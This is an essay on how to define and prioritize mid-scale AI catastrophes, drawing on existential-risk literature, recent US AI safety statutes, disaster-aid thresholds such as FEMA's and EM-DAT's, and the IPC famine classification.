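# How to prioritize AI catastrophes between everyday harm and existential risk

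## What counts as a mid-scale AI catastrophe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm on very different scales. A welfare agency's biased software may wrongly reject a family's claim for benefits. An error in AI-assisted military targeting may kill 150 people in a few minutes. A future AI system that its makers cannot control might, in the worst case researchers discuss, cause human extinction. The field of AI ethics works on cases like the benefits claim, and the field of AI safety works on extinction. It is less clear who works on the targeting error, or on any other AI failure that could kill dozens, thousands or millions of people without threatening humanity's survival.

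*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI ethics to applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. AI ethics researchers mostly study systems already in use. They ask whether a system treats people fairly, who is accountable for its mistakes, and whether the people it affects can find out how it reached a decision. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites typical findings, including face-analysis software with unequal error rates across groups and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients. The field's proposed remedies often lie outside the software, in regulation, institutions, or giving the public a say in design.

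AI safety started from arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines far more capable than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then recast these concerns as engineering problems, such as a system that finds an unintended shortcut to its reward. The field now covers alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), control (limiting the damage if it doesn't) and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model). In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics. They found that AI ethics focuses on injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety focuses on anticipating what more capable systems might do. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems and weak governance.

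Silva wrote short definitions of AI ethics and AI safety to sort 69,290 conference papers. AI ethics is defined as research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. AI safety is defined as research on securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. The targeting error fits the wording of the ethics definition but is nothing like its examples. It fits the safety definition only if the system is highly capable or if 150 deaths count as a catastrophe.

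### Measuring harm

A few terms come first. The severity of an event is how much harm it does if it happens, and its probability is how likely it is to happen. Multiplying them gives the expected harm:

expected harm = probability × severity

Baum's *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009) defines risk generally as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause. A 1 in 100 chance this year of an accident that kills 10,000 people has an expected harm of 100 deaths. So does a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills 10 million. The risk from a whole class of accidents is the sum of these products.

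A severity tier is a range on a scale of how much harm events do. A threshold is the level of harm at which an event enters a tier and some rule, payment or duty starts to apply. If a government releases emergency money once a flood has killed 100 people, the threshold is 100 deaths. Because tiers depend only on severity, the two accidents in the example would probably fall into different tiers even though their expected harm is the same. We therefore can't decide how much effort a risk deserves from its tier alone.

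### Existential and global catastrophic risk

At the top of the scale are existential risks, which Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined as those whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) keeps both parts of the definition and divides the category into four: extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilization with an irreparable flaw, and one that goes well at first but is later ruined. Philosophers still argue over the details. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the options, including whether the definition should be based on lost potential or lost expected value.

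A risk is existential if it would permanently damage humanity's prospects, so a large death toll isn't enough. Bostrom's example is a limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, which would destroy the cities it hit but would not end humanity's prospects. Permanent worldwide stagnation, however, could count as existential even if nobody died violently.

Behind these definitions is a grid. Bostrom splits total harm into scope, meaning how many people an event affects, and how badly it affects each of them, which the 2002 paper calls intensity and the 2013 paper calls severity. The first version had only six boxes: personal, local or global scope, and endurable or terminal intensity. This is the 2013 version, with Bostrom's own examples:

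| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational (nearly all future generations) | One original Picasso destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |
| Trans-generational (numerous generations) | One beetle species lost | Dark age | Aging |
| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local (one region or group) | Congestion from one extra car | Recession in one country | Genocide |
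| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

Most events that kill between dozens and millions of people belong in the same box as genocide, where the scope is local and the severity crushing. An accident with 60 deaths goes there, and so does a regional disaster with six million. A faulty program that kills a few people in each of forty countries is hard to place on the grid, because the victims don't live in one region and are nowhere near a large part of humanity. *A New Typology of Risks*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, objects that the scope axis mixes reach in space (personal, local and global) with reach in time (trans-generational).

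Bostrom built the grid to pick out its top-right corner, so this isn't much of a criticism of him. But it means anyone interested in the middle needs numbers.

The other established term, global catastrophic risk, has loose numerical bounds. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, use it for a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They include a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some part of the world escapes, but exclude one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake. They call the definition "vague" and don't set a cut-off between these two levels. Later writers have tended to treat the definition as more exact. Baum, for instance, reads the book as setting a floor of roughly 10 million deaths, although it gives that number only as a clear case.

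### The working band

The working definition of a mid-scale catastrophe is an event, or a linked set of failures, that causes at least about 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no more than about 10 million deaths.

Both edges are conventions, and other numbers would be defensible. The lower one follows recent American law. *California SB 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both set the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows an earlier draft with the threshold at 100 people, and New York's original act also used 100, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The current figure is useful because large AI developers already have duties that refer to it, so evidence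 about harms of that size should accumulate in a comparable form.

The statutes only roughly match the working band. They count serious injuries together with deaths, so an accident with 10 dead and 45 badly hurt would exceed their threshold but fall short of the band's minimum of 50 deaths. They also cover only the most compute-intensive models and a short list of ways to do harm, while the working band includes any AI system.

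The upper limit follows Baum's stricter reading of the older literature. An AI disaster that killed two million people would be mid-scale under the working definition, though Bostrom and Cirkovic would leave open whether it was also a global catastrophe. This overlap seems tolerable because the band is meant to mark out harms that resemble neither everyday cases nor extinction scenarios, and two million deaths is such a harm.

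Other writers set the upper limit much higher. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. The only risks they place below that are individual and local ones, which they say currently harm thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. An event that affected 20 million people would not fit well in either group.

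The money figures are even rougher. A threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion implies $20 million per casualty, while both pairs of figures in the 2008 book imply $1 million per death, a twentyfold difference. Nobody seems to have meant these as exchange rates, but any scale that accepts either casualties or money implies one.

The band also spans a factor of 200,000, from harm on the scale of a bus crash to harm on the scale of a great famine. It is useful as a name for this range of harm, but anyone who wants to rank the risks inside it will have to divide it further.

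### Three ways to get there

The simplest form of mid-scale harm is a single sudden event in which many people die because, for example, an AI system misidentifies a target or mishandles an industrial process. The nearest real case is probably the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, but the role of AI remains unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

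Harm can also come from many simultaneous failures with a shared cause. In a hypothetical case, 400 hospitals use the same AI model to recommend drug doses, and an update introduces an error for patients with weak kidneys. One patient dies at each hospital before anyone notices, for a total of 400 deaths, but no single hospital sees anything that looks like a disaster.

The "flash crash" of 2010 comes close to this pattern, though the harm was financial. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, describes how trading algorithms from a variety of companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards. Unlike in the hospital case, the trouble came from the way different programs reacted to one another, with no common defect behind it. In both cases, though, an inspection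 of any one system could easily have missed the danger.

The slowest route is the accumulation of small harms. Critch and Russell compare it to traces of lead in food, which nobody can detect in a given meal but which damage mental health over years. In their fictional AI example, employers start using an algorithm that predicts who is likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past convicts can't find work, some of them steal to get by, the police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and the new arrests confirm the predictions. Each rejected job application is a small, everyday harm of the kind that AI ethics studies. Critch and Russell think harms to individuals become societal in scale once they are widespread enough.

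The health-care algorithm that under-referred Black patients is one real candidate for the first steps of such a process, since missed treatment can shorten lives. But deciding whether it ever reached 50 deaths would require a statistical estimate of how many patients would have lived with proper referral, and people can dispute an estimate more easily than a count of known deaths.

Adding up harms over time also creates a counting problem. A flaw that kills one person a week passes 50 deaths within a year, and almost any steady harm will eventually do the same. A count therefore needs a stated period and a stated link between the deaths, such as the same model, the same defect or the same decision to deploy. The Californian and New York laws avoid this problem by requiring a single incident. That makes them easier to apply, but it excludes slow harms and could lead to disputes over whether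 the 400 hospital deaths were one incident or 400.

### What a death count leaves out

Deaths are a convenient measure because people record them and can compare them across very different kinds of disaster. But a death count misses a lot of other harm, most obviously injury. Bostrom counts permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence as terminal outcomes for a person, alongside death, and gives permanent enslavement as an example for a whole group.

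A dollar threshold captures some harm to livelihoods, but it gives more weight to people who have more money to lose. If an automated system wrongly stripped 100,000 poor households of $5,000 each, many of them might lose their homes, yet the total would be $500 million, half of what the threshold requires. The total also depends on which losses count as damage. The New York State Legislature excluded falls in the value of shares, so the paper losses of the flash crash would not count under its act, however large.

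Harms to rights and to politics are harder to fit in. Grey and Segerie include among catastrophic risks AI surveillance that gives an authoritarian government control over hundreds of millions of people, and disinformation that makes democratic decisions impossible, though neither has to kill anyone. Silva argues that defining catastrophe means deciding in advance whose suffering counts as a disaster and whose counts as mere bias, and that racial harm to Black people nearly always counts as bias.

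It seems better to use deaths and damage to decide which events fall in the band, and to record injuries, lost livelihoods and violations of rights separately, than to convert every harm into a single number. The conversion rates, such as how many years of wrongful imprisonment equal one death, would be even more arbitrary than the dollar figures. The drawback of using deaths and damage is that a stolen election with no casualties stays outside the band, and someone has to argue for its importance on other grounds.

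## How do severity thresholds steer disaster attention and relief money?

Governments and aid organizations have sorted natural disasters by size for decades, so disaster relief is a good source of evidence on what a threshold such as 50 deaths can do. A threshold may affect which events people count and which events receive money. Both effects are easy to overestimate, because large disasters would draw more attention and aid than small ones even without a threshold. A correlation between crossing a threshold and getting help is therefore weak evidence that the threshold made a difference.

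### Which disasters enter the statistics

EM-DAT is a global disaster database at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. According to Delforge, a researcher there, the university's disaster research center set it up in 1988, originally with the World Health Organization, mainly for people who make decisions about disaster preparedness. EM-DAT lists "priority setting" among its purposes. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, a disaster needs to meet only one of these conditions:

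- at least ten people dead or missing
- at least 100 people hurt, made homeless or otherwise affected
- an appeal for help from abroad, or a declared state of emergency

There are also looser secondary criteria, mostly for older events that lack figures, such as being the worst disaster in a country or region.

EM-DAT's threshold for including a disaster is low. A flood that kills nobody qualifies if it drives 100 people from their homes, and an industrial accident needs only 10 deaths, so one with 50 would easily qualify. But EM-DAT's *Data Structure and Content* restricts technological disasters to unintentional accidents and excludes conflict, violence and terrorism. EM-DAT would therefore probably exclude a mistaken military strike that killed 150 people, regardless of AI's role.

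Radix's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis*, a critique from a disaster research site, calls EM-DAT's thresholds of 10 deaths or 100 people affected arbitrary. In its example, lightning kills nine people in a village of 90. The village has lost a tenth of its population, but EM-DAT does not record the event if the village copes with help from nearby and cannot declare an emergency.

Another database, DesInventar, effectively has no entry criteria, according to *Disaster records*, a guide from the Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery. UN disaster researchers distinguish extensive risk, meaning frequent small losses, from intensive risk, meaning rare large ones. Suppose that over ten years a country has 200 floods that kill five people each and one earthquake that kills 500. The floods cause two thirds of the deaths. If none of them affects 100 people or leads to an emergency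 declaration or a call for foreign help, EM-DAT would contain only the earthquake, and a minister who relied on it would conclude that earthquakes were the country's main problem. DesInventar could contain all 201 events. How much a threshold of ten deaths misses depends on how a country's losses divide between extensive and intensive risk, and nobody can work that out from a database that omits the small events.

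The 400 hospital deaths in the previous section's dosing example would go missing in the same way unless someone noticed that they belonged together.

Thresholds clearly change the statistics. It is much less clear that EM-DAT's thresholds change where money goes, since they are rules for a database and do not release aid. Some of the causation runs the other way, because a government's call for international assistance is enough for an event to be included. A comparison of aid for disasters inside and outside EM-DAT would therefore show a gap even if no donor had ever looked at the database.

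### News coverage and foreign relief

The causal evidence is better for news coverage. In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government sent the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of nearly the same size. The US ambassador declared that storm a disaster two days later, which allowed the government to send relief.

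Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this was a general pattern. They matched 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, taken from the EM-DAT database, with an archive of evening news broadcasts and the records of the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance (OFDA), usually the first US agency to arrive after a disaster abroad. The networks covered around 10% of the disasters, and OFDA gave relief in 19%.

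OFDA had no numerical threshold for declaring a disaster. An ambassador could declare one if it was too large for the affected community to cope with, the community's representatives wanted help, and a response was in the US government's interest. The declaration released at most $25,000, a limit raised to $50,000 in 2002, but larger sums could follow. In fiscal year 2002, other US agencies spent an average of four dollars for every dollar from OFDA.

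Comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would be misleading, because severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, and a count of the dead and affected captures only part of their severity. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked for things that change coverage but are unrelated to how bad a foreign disaster is. One was the Olympic Games, which take up a lot of broadcast time on dates fixed years in advance. The other was "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical network broadcast spent on its top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, for instance, the top three stories took up 16.5 minutes of a half-hour program.

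Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news, from a baseline of 10%, and 6 points less likely to receive relief, from a baseline of 19%. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

Busy news might also distract officials directly, in which case reduced television coverage wouldn't be what lowered relief. Eisensee and Strömberg checked this by dropping the most politically charged Olympics (the summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984), and the effect on relief was just as strong. They also dropped the periods with the heaviest news, since a quiet news week shouldn't make ambassadors more attentive to disasters. The estimates stayed similar but became much less precise.

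For borderline disasters, which made the news only if little else was happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points (with a standard error of about 25). Averaged over all disasters, the effect was probably no more than 16 points, because the largest, such as the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, would have received relief without coverage, and many small ones would not have received it even with coverage. If AI accidents follow the same pattern, media attention will matter most for accidents that are serious but not so large that a response is certain, which includes a good part of the mid-scale band.

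The type of disaster mattered too. The table shows three of the paper's results for each type: how often the networks covered it, how many deaths it needed to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster with one death, and how often OFDA gave relief.

| Disaster type | Share in the news | Deaths needed for equal coverage | Share receiving US relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
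| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Fire | 14% | 12 | 13% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 | 6% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 | 1% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The paper's introduction rounds the last ratio to 40,000 and assigns it to droughts, but in its table the figure belongs to food shortages.

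I would not take the extreme ratios literally.

The average volcanic disaster in the sample killed 853 people, so a food shortage would need about 33 million deaths to get the same coverage, but the deadliest event in the data killed 1.3 million. The ratios are also very sensitive to small errors because the model uses the logarithm of deaths. Changing the food-shortage estimate by one standard error would multiply or divide its ratio by about five. The finding that sudden, visually dramatic disasters got far more coverage per death than slow ones is more believable than the exact ratios. An African disaster also needed 45 times as many deaths as a similar European one to get the same coverage.

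Even without a formal threshold, relief officials responded to need as well as to news coverage. Droughts were rarely on television but received relief more often than earthquakes did, probably because the average drought affected 5.7 million people and the average earthquake 173,000. A tenfold rise in the number of people affected increased the chance of relief by about ten percentage points but the chance of coverage by only three.

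### The American damage threshold

Federal disaster aid in the United States involves a numerical threshold. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the Stafford Act lets a president declare a major disaster at a governor's request after finding that the disaster is beyond the capabilities of the state and its local governments. FEMA first makes a recommendation. For its Public Assistance program, which pays at least 75% of the cost of emergency response and infrastructure repairs, FEMA compares the damage with a threshold based on the state's population.

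Maryland Department of Emergency Management's *FEMA PA Thresholds and Indicators FFY2025* gives the figures for one state. The statewide indicator for the 2025 fiscal year was $1.89 per resident, and Maryland had 6,177,224 residents at the 2020 census:

threshold = 6,177,224 × $1.89 ≈ $11.67 million

Counties have a separate indicator, $4.72 per resident in the same year. For Allegany County, with 68,106 people, that comes to $321,460.

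FEMA raises its per capita impact indicator for inflation. FEMA's *Per Capita Impact Indicator and Project Thresholds* lists it at $1.11 in 2004, and it rose to $2.01 on October 1, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (2026). FEMA also sets a minimum of $1 million in damage, which it had never increased as of 2020 (FEMA, 2020). When it chose that figure, the agency believed even the least populous states could recover from that much damage on their own.

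Above a much higher threshold, FEMA can recommend that the federal government pay up to 90% of the costs. FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026) sets this threshold at $189 per resident for disasters declared in 2026. For Maryland, that is about $1.17 billion, roughly a hundred times the damage needed to qualify for aid.

The jump in aid at the lower threshold can discourage prevention. Suppose a flood in Maryland in 2025 causes $12 million in eligible damage and the president declares a disaster. The federal government pays at least $9 million, leaving the state and its local governments to pay $3 million or less. If better drains had kept the damage to $11 million, the flood would have fallen below the threshold, and the state and local governments might have had to pay all $11 million, at least $8 million more. FEMA makes the cutoff less rigid by also considering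 insurance, earlier work to reduce hazards, local impacts and other disasters in the previous 12 months.

Voters seem to push in the same direction. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021) reports that Americans reward the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. This political bias would exist without any threshold, but a rule that pays only after damage has happened does nothing to correct it.

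### Whether the threshold is too low

The main official criticism is that too many disasters qualify. According to Legis1, a site that follows Congress, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) and FEMA have found the Public Assistance thresholds too low. Part of the problem is that the indicator was not fully adjusted for inflation between 1986 and 1999. To make up for this, a council that President Trump appointed to review FEMA recommended raising it from $1.94, its level in the 2026 fiscal year, to $2.99. The American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change* reports that, by the council's analysis, 29% of past declarations would have missed the higher threshold. Maryland's threshold would rise from about $12 million to $18.5 million.

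The argument for a higher threshold starts from the Stafford Act's own test, that federal aid is for disasters that overwhelm a state. By that test, the federal government shouldn't pay for disasters a state could have handled, and doing so may discourage the state from saving for the next one. The FEMA Review Council wanted to reserve aid for "truly significant events", according to Smart Cities Dive, and to make states spend a minimum amount each year before asking for a disaster declaration. The National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026) warns that many communities, especially small and rural ones, would find it harder to qualify.

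Both sides have a point, partly because damage per resident is a poor measure of whether a disaster has overwhelmed a place. Two states with equal populations have the same threshold even if one has twice the tax revenue. A storm that ruins one small town can leave the state's total well below the threshold. Raising the indicator would correct for the inflation it missed but wouldn't solve either of these problems.

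The council's report, approved on May 7, 2026, also proposed replacing the per-capita formula with predefined measures that would trigger federal support, according to PBS's *Trump-appointed FEMA review board reveals recommendations for changing the agency*. Disaster aid would then pay out more like some insurance contracts. Many of the changes need legislation. Miller (2026) reported in *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* that FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, told state officials in October to build up enough reserves to handle most disasters without federal help. Hamilton said changes could begin within six months, but the administration had not announced any when the article was written.

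### What happened when the president stopped following the number

For years, the threshold itself seems to have strongly influenced which requests were approved. Frank (2026), in *It's three times harder for blue states to get disaster funding*, reviewed records going back to 2007 and found that presidents through Joe Biden approved every Public Assistance request in which FEMA found damage above the threshold. Michael Coen, a former FEMA chief of staff, said that in his experience the agency based its recommendation on the threshold about 100% of the time. Exceeding it by a small margin could be enough, as in March 2025, when Trump approved aid for Oklahoma after FEMA estimated damage of $7,532,751, less than $40,000 above the state's threshold.

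This is good evidence that officials used the threshold, but it isn't a causal estimate. A causal estimate would require comparing disasters just above the threshold with similar ones just below it, and a perfect approval rate above the threshold doesn't show how many requests below it were also approved.

In April 2025, Trump denied a request from Washington State, although FEMA had documented $34 million in storm damage, above the $14.5 million threshold. By March 2026 there had been nine such denials, six of them in states with a Democratic governor and two Democratic senators. Maryland, one of the states denied, documented $33.7 million in flood damage, according to the Daily Herald. That was about 2.9 times the threshold in the calculation above, but Trump still rejected the state's appeal.

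In July 2026, Trump denied disaster aid to four more states for damage from a February snowstorm. New Jersey had $84.4 million in damage against a threshold of roughly $18.5 million, and Rhode Island's $19 million was about ten times its threshold (Frank, 2026, *Trump denies disaster aid for four Democratic-led states*). Two days earlier, Trump had approved $8.6 million for Louisiana, which had only about reached its threshold. FEMA replied that snowstorm damage must be "genuinely extraordinary" and that East Coast states should generally manage major snowstorms themselves. But its regional offices had already found that the four states met the government's thresholds (Frank, 2026, *FEMA Said Yes to Dem State Disaster Requests. Trump Killed Them Anyway*).

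The partisan gap in aid approvals depends on how states are grouped. Lieb and Wildeman (2026), in *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats*, grouped them by the governor's party. Frank's March analysis included only states where one party held the governorship and both Senate seats, and found approval rates of 89% for Republican states and 23% for Democratic ones. In his first term, Trump approved 93% of requests from Democratic-led states. The White House denies any political motive and says Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than earlier presidents did.

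Approval rates alone can't settle the question, because states have different kinds of disasters. That difference doesn't explain the denials above the threshold as easily. FEMA's formula hardly changed between 2024 and 2026 except for inflation, so it can't have caused the new pattern. A stricter policy on declarations could explain fewer approvals overall, but not easily the approval of small losses in some states and the rejection of much larger ones in others.

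Politics may also affect the process before a request reaches the president. Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, combined FEMA records with models of where floodwater went to measure flooding independently of officials' judgment. When a county's political alignment with the president was one standard deviation lower, FEMA staff's decisions shifted against it by 4 percentage points. The effect is small next to the recent denials, but it suggests that even the assessments behind a numerical threshold aren't fully neutral.

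A severity scale for AI harms would start out much like EM-DAT, as a way of deciding what to count. That could be valuable for harms that nobody currently adds up, but it wouldn't by itself release money or oblige anyone to act. FEMA's threshold steered money because presidents treated it as close to binding for at least 18 years, although the law never required them to.

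## Does adding middle tiers to an alarm system change the response?

The American threshold for federal disaster aid is mostly a yes-or-no test. A scale with several grades might get help to people sooner, because officials could respond before a situation reached the worst grade. The alarm systems for famine and nuclear accidents have several grades, and the system for international health emergencies gained a second level in 2025.

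### The five phases of hunger

A consortium of about 20 organizations runs the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which dates from 2004. In each of about 30 countries, a working group of food analysts places every area in one of five phases: minimal (1), stressed (2), crisis (3), emergency (4) or famine (5). In Phase 3, households can barely feed themselves, or can do so only by giving up things they need to make a living, such as livestock. By Phase 4, more people than usual are dying. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, says the IPC is unique in explicitly including Phase 3, so the system had a deliberate middle tier from early on.

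An area enters Phase 3 when at least 20% of its people are in Phase 3 or worse. IPC guidance then calls for urgent action, but nobody is required to fund it. Donors and governments do consult the phases when they allocate about $6 billion of food aid a year.

Famine has three conditions, as FEWS NET (2024), the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network, sets them out:

- at least 20% of the population faces an extreme lack of food
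- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease

In a district of 100,000 people, the last condition means 20 deaths a day, so the district would pass 50 deaths, the bottom of the mid-scale band, in less than three days. Mortality surveys often ask households about the previous three months. If a survey found a death rate that only just met the condition, about 1,800 people in the district would have died over that period.

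Extreme hunger can also exist without a famine. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) explains that households can be in Phase 5, which the IPC calls "catastrophe" when it applies to households, even when their area as a whole is not. If 19,000 people in the same district were starving, they would fall just short of the 20% condition.

Lumey and colleagues argue in *Rethinking current famine classification* that deaths come too late to be a useful alarm. In the occupied western Netherlands in 1944, rations fell below subsistence three months before mortality rose. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs* reports that by March 1945 infant mortality in the major cities was four times its prewar level, but child deaths still wouldn't have met today's famine threshold.

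### Somalia in 2011

The lower phases and their warnings are supposed to make up for this delay, but in Somalia they didn't. FEWS NET and an FAO unit gave 11 months of early warning, including a specific famine warning in March 2011, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012). The UN declared famine in two regions on July 20, 2011, and in four more areas over the next two months.

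In *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia, 2010-2012*, Checchi and Robinson (2013) give a best estimate of 258,000 excess deaths between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them among children under five. They estimated total deaths by combining about 200 household surveys with a statistical model for the places and months without a survey, then subtracted the deaths they would have expected without the emergency. Two other ways of estimating those expected deaths, in which they had less confidence, gave excess death totals as low as 143,000.

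Excess deaths began to rise in October 2010, nine months before the famine declaration of July 20, 2011. FSNAU's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died* puts the peak at about 30,000 a month from May to August 2011, which implies roughly 80,000 deaths between the start of May and the declaration. An FAO official told the BBC that about half of the victims died before the declaration, according to a news report reposted on the blog franciskimu (2013). That seems plausible given the monthly figures.

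Most of the money came after the famine declaration. Maxwell, Day and Hailey (2023) found in the Feinstein International Center's *Do Famine Declarations Really Lead to Increased Funding?* that donors committed or paid $94 million in the four months before July 2011 and $1.03 billion in the four months starting that July. Australia had given no more than about a tenth of its eventual total before the declaration, and announced around 60% of the total between July 20 and July 25. According to DFAT's *Evaluation of Australia's response to the Horn of Africa humanitarian crisis, 2011*, donors found it hard to justify prioritizing one crisis over others without a declaration of famine. Somalia had also come close to famine before without reaching it, so some agencies may have become used to counting on the next rains to prevent one.

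But US policy also changed around July. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) attributes much of the delay to the war and Western counterterrorism policy. The UN's World Food Programme left south-central Somalia in January 2010, and al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled the worst-hit areas, then banned it from returning. Other agencies feared prosecution under American law if they worked in al-Shabaab's territory. Maxwell and his co-authors note that the US government worked out a legal exemption at about the same time as the declaration, so some of the elevenfold increase probably reflects the exemption. Those obstacles also mean that more money in March might not have reached many of the people who needed it.

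### Warnings below the level of famine

Food analysts now have several labels for situations that are close to famine. In November 2026, for example, IPC's *Millions face high levels of acute food insecurity and malnutrition* (2026) reported that the risk of famine in Baidoa, Somalia, was receding. Maxwell and his co-authors compared funding before and after 16 uses of these labels between 2011 and 2022. The table groups their figures. In the last column, 2 means funding doubled and 0.5 means it halved.

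| Label | Meaning | Cases | Cases where funding rose | Funding after ÷ funding before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine or Famine Likely | Evidence for all three conditions, or for two with no data on the third | 4 | 3 | 0.8 to 11.0 |
| Famine projection | Famine is the most likely outcome within months | 3 | 1 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Risk of Famine | Famine is plausible but not the most likely outcome | 5 | 2 | 0.7 to 3.0 |
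| Population in Phase 5 | Some people face famine-level hunger, but too few for a famine | 4 | 1 | 0.6 to 2.8 |

Funding rose in only seven of the 16 cases, and the three largest increases were all in Somalia. In the four months after the UN declared famine in part of South Sudan in 2017, funding was 45% higher than before, but the country's annual total stayed at about $1.2 billion from 2016 to 2018. The declaration may have affected when the money arrived more than how much arrived.

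Maxwell and colleagues conclude that warnings (projections and Risk of Famine statements) seem to have a bigger impact than declarations, but I don't think their figures show this. Funding rose after three of the eight warnings and three of the four declarations. One of the drops after a warning is also misleading, because the four months before the August 2022 projection for Somalia already included American money that arrived after an earlier warning. The comparison includes no countries without a warning, and donors fix much of their spending long in advance, so funding could easily have moved up or down for other reasons.

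Even so, the Somali cases are encouraging. After a famine projection in January 2017, funding over matching four-month periods rose from $202 million to $570 million, and conditions never reached the famine thresholds. DFID, then Britain's aid department, reviewed the response and gave aid part of the credit for this, but said nobody can know whether famine would have occurred with less of it. Donors apparently acted earlier partly because they remembered 2011. The new warning did not oblige them to pay, so a lower tier can sometimes work without a binding rule.

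Stronger evidence comes from Afghanistan. *From Food Crisis to Resource Allocation* matches aid payments to each region's IPC phase and uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in funding where the phase got worse with the change elsewhere over the same period. This removes trends that affected the whole country. Moves into Phase 4 led to a statistically significant increase in funding, though too small to meet the need. Kim (2026), in a later version of the study, describes it as the first evaluation of how aid responds to IPC alerts below the national level. Phase 4 is a middle tier with no guaranteed payment, so this is fairly direct evidence that such tiers can change the response.

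Even a top-tier alarm has little effect if donors are cutting their budgets. In 2025 the IPC identified famine in Gaza Governorate and parts of Sudan, according to UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen*. Global humanitarian funding fell that year from $37 billion to $21 billion, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Global Collapse in Funding for the Food Insecure*.

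### Staying just under 20%

In *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, Lentz, Baylis, Michelson and colleagues (2025) found that analysts undercount hunger. They studied nearly 10,000 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023, covering 917 million people. Many donors suspect analysts of exaggerating hunger instead, which analysts would have a reason to do if Phase 3 helps an area attract aid.

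The researchers first checked whether results clustered unnaturally near the 20% line. The number of areas with 15%, 20% or 25% of their people in Phase 3 or worse should follow a fairly smooth curve, because hunger doesn't change abruptly at 20%. They grouped the assessments into steps of five percentage points, fitted a smooth curve to the steps not close to the line, and compared the real counts with that curve. There were 46% more areas at 15% than the curve predicted, but 15% fewer at 25% and 19% fewer at 30%. At 20% the shortfall was only 3%, too small to distinguish from chance. Working groups seem to have placed many areas that would otherwise have been above the line just below it.

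For a second test, the researchers used the survey indicators the working groups had relied on, which were available for 1,849 assessments. A simple average of the indicators implied that 293 million people were in Phase 3 or worse. The working groups had counted 227 million, which would mean they missed more than one in five of them.

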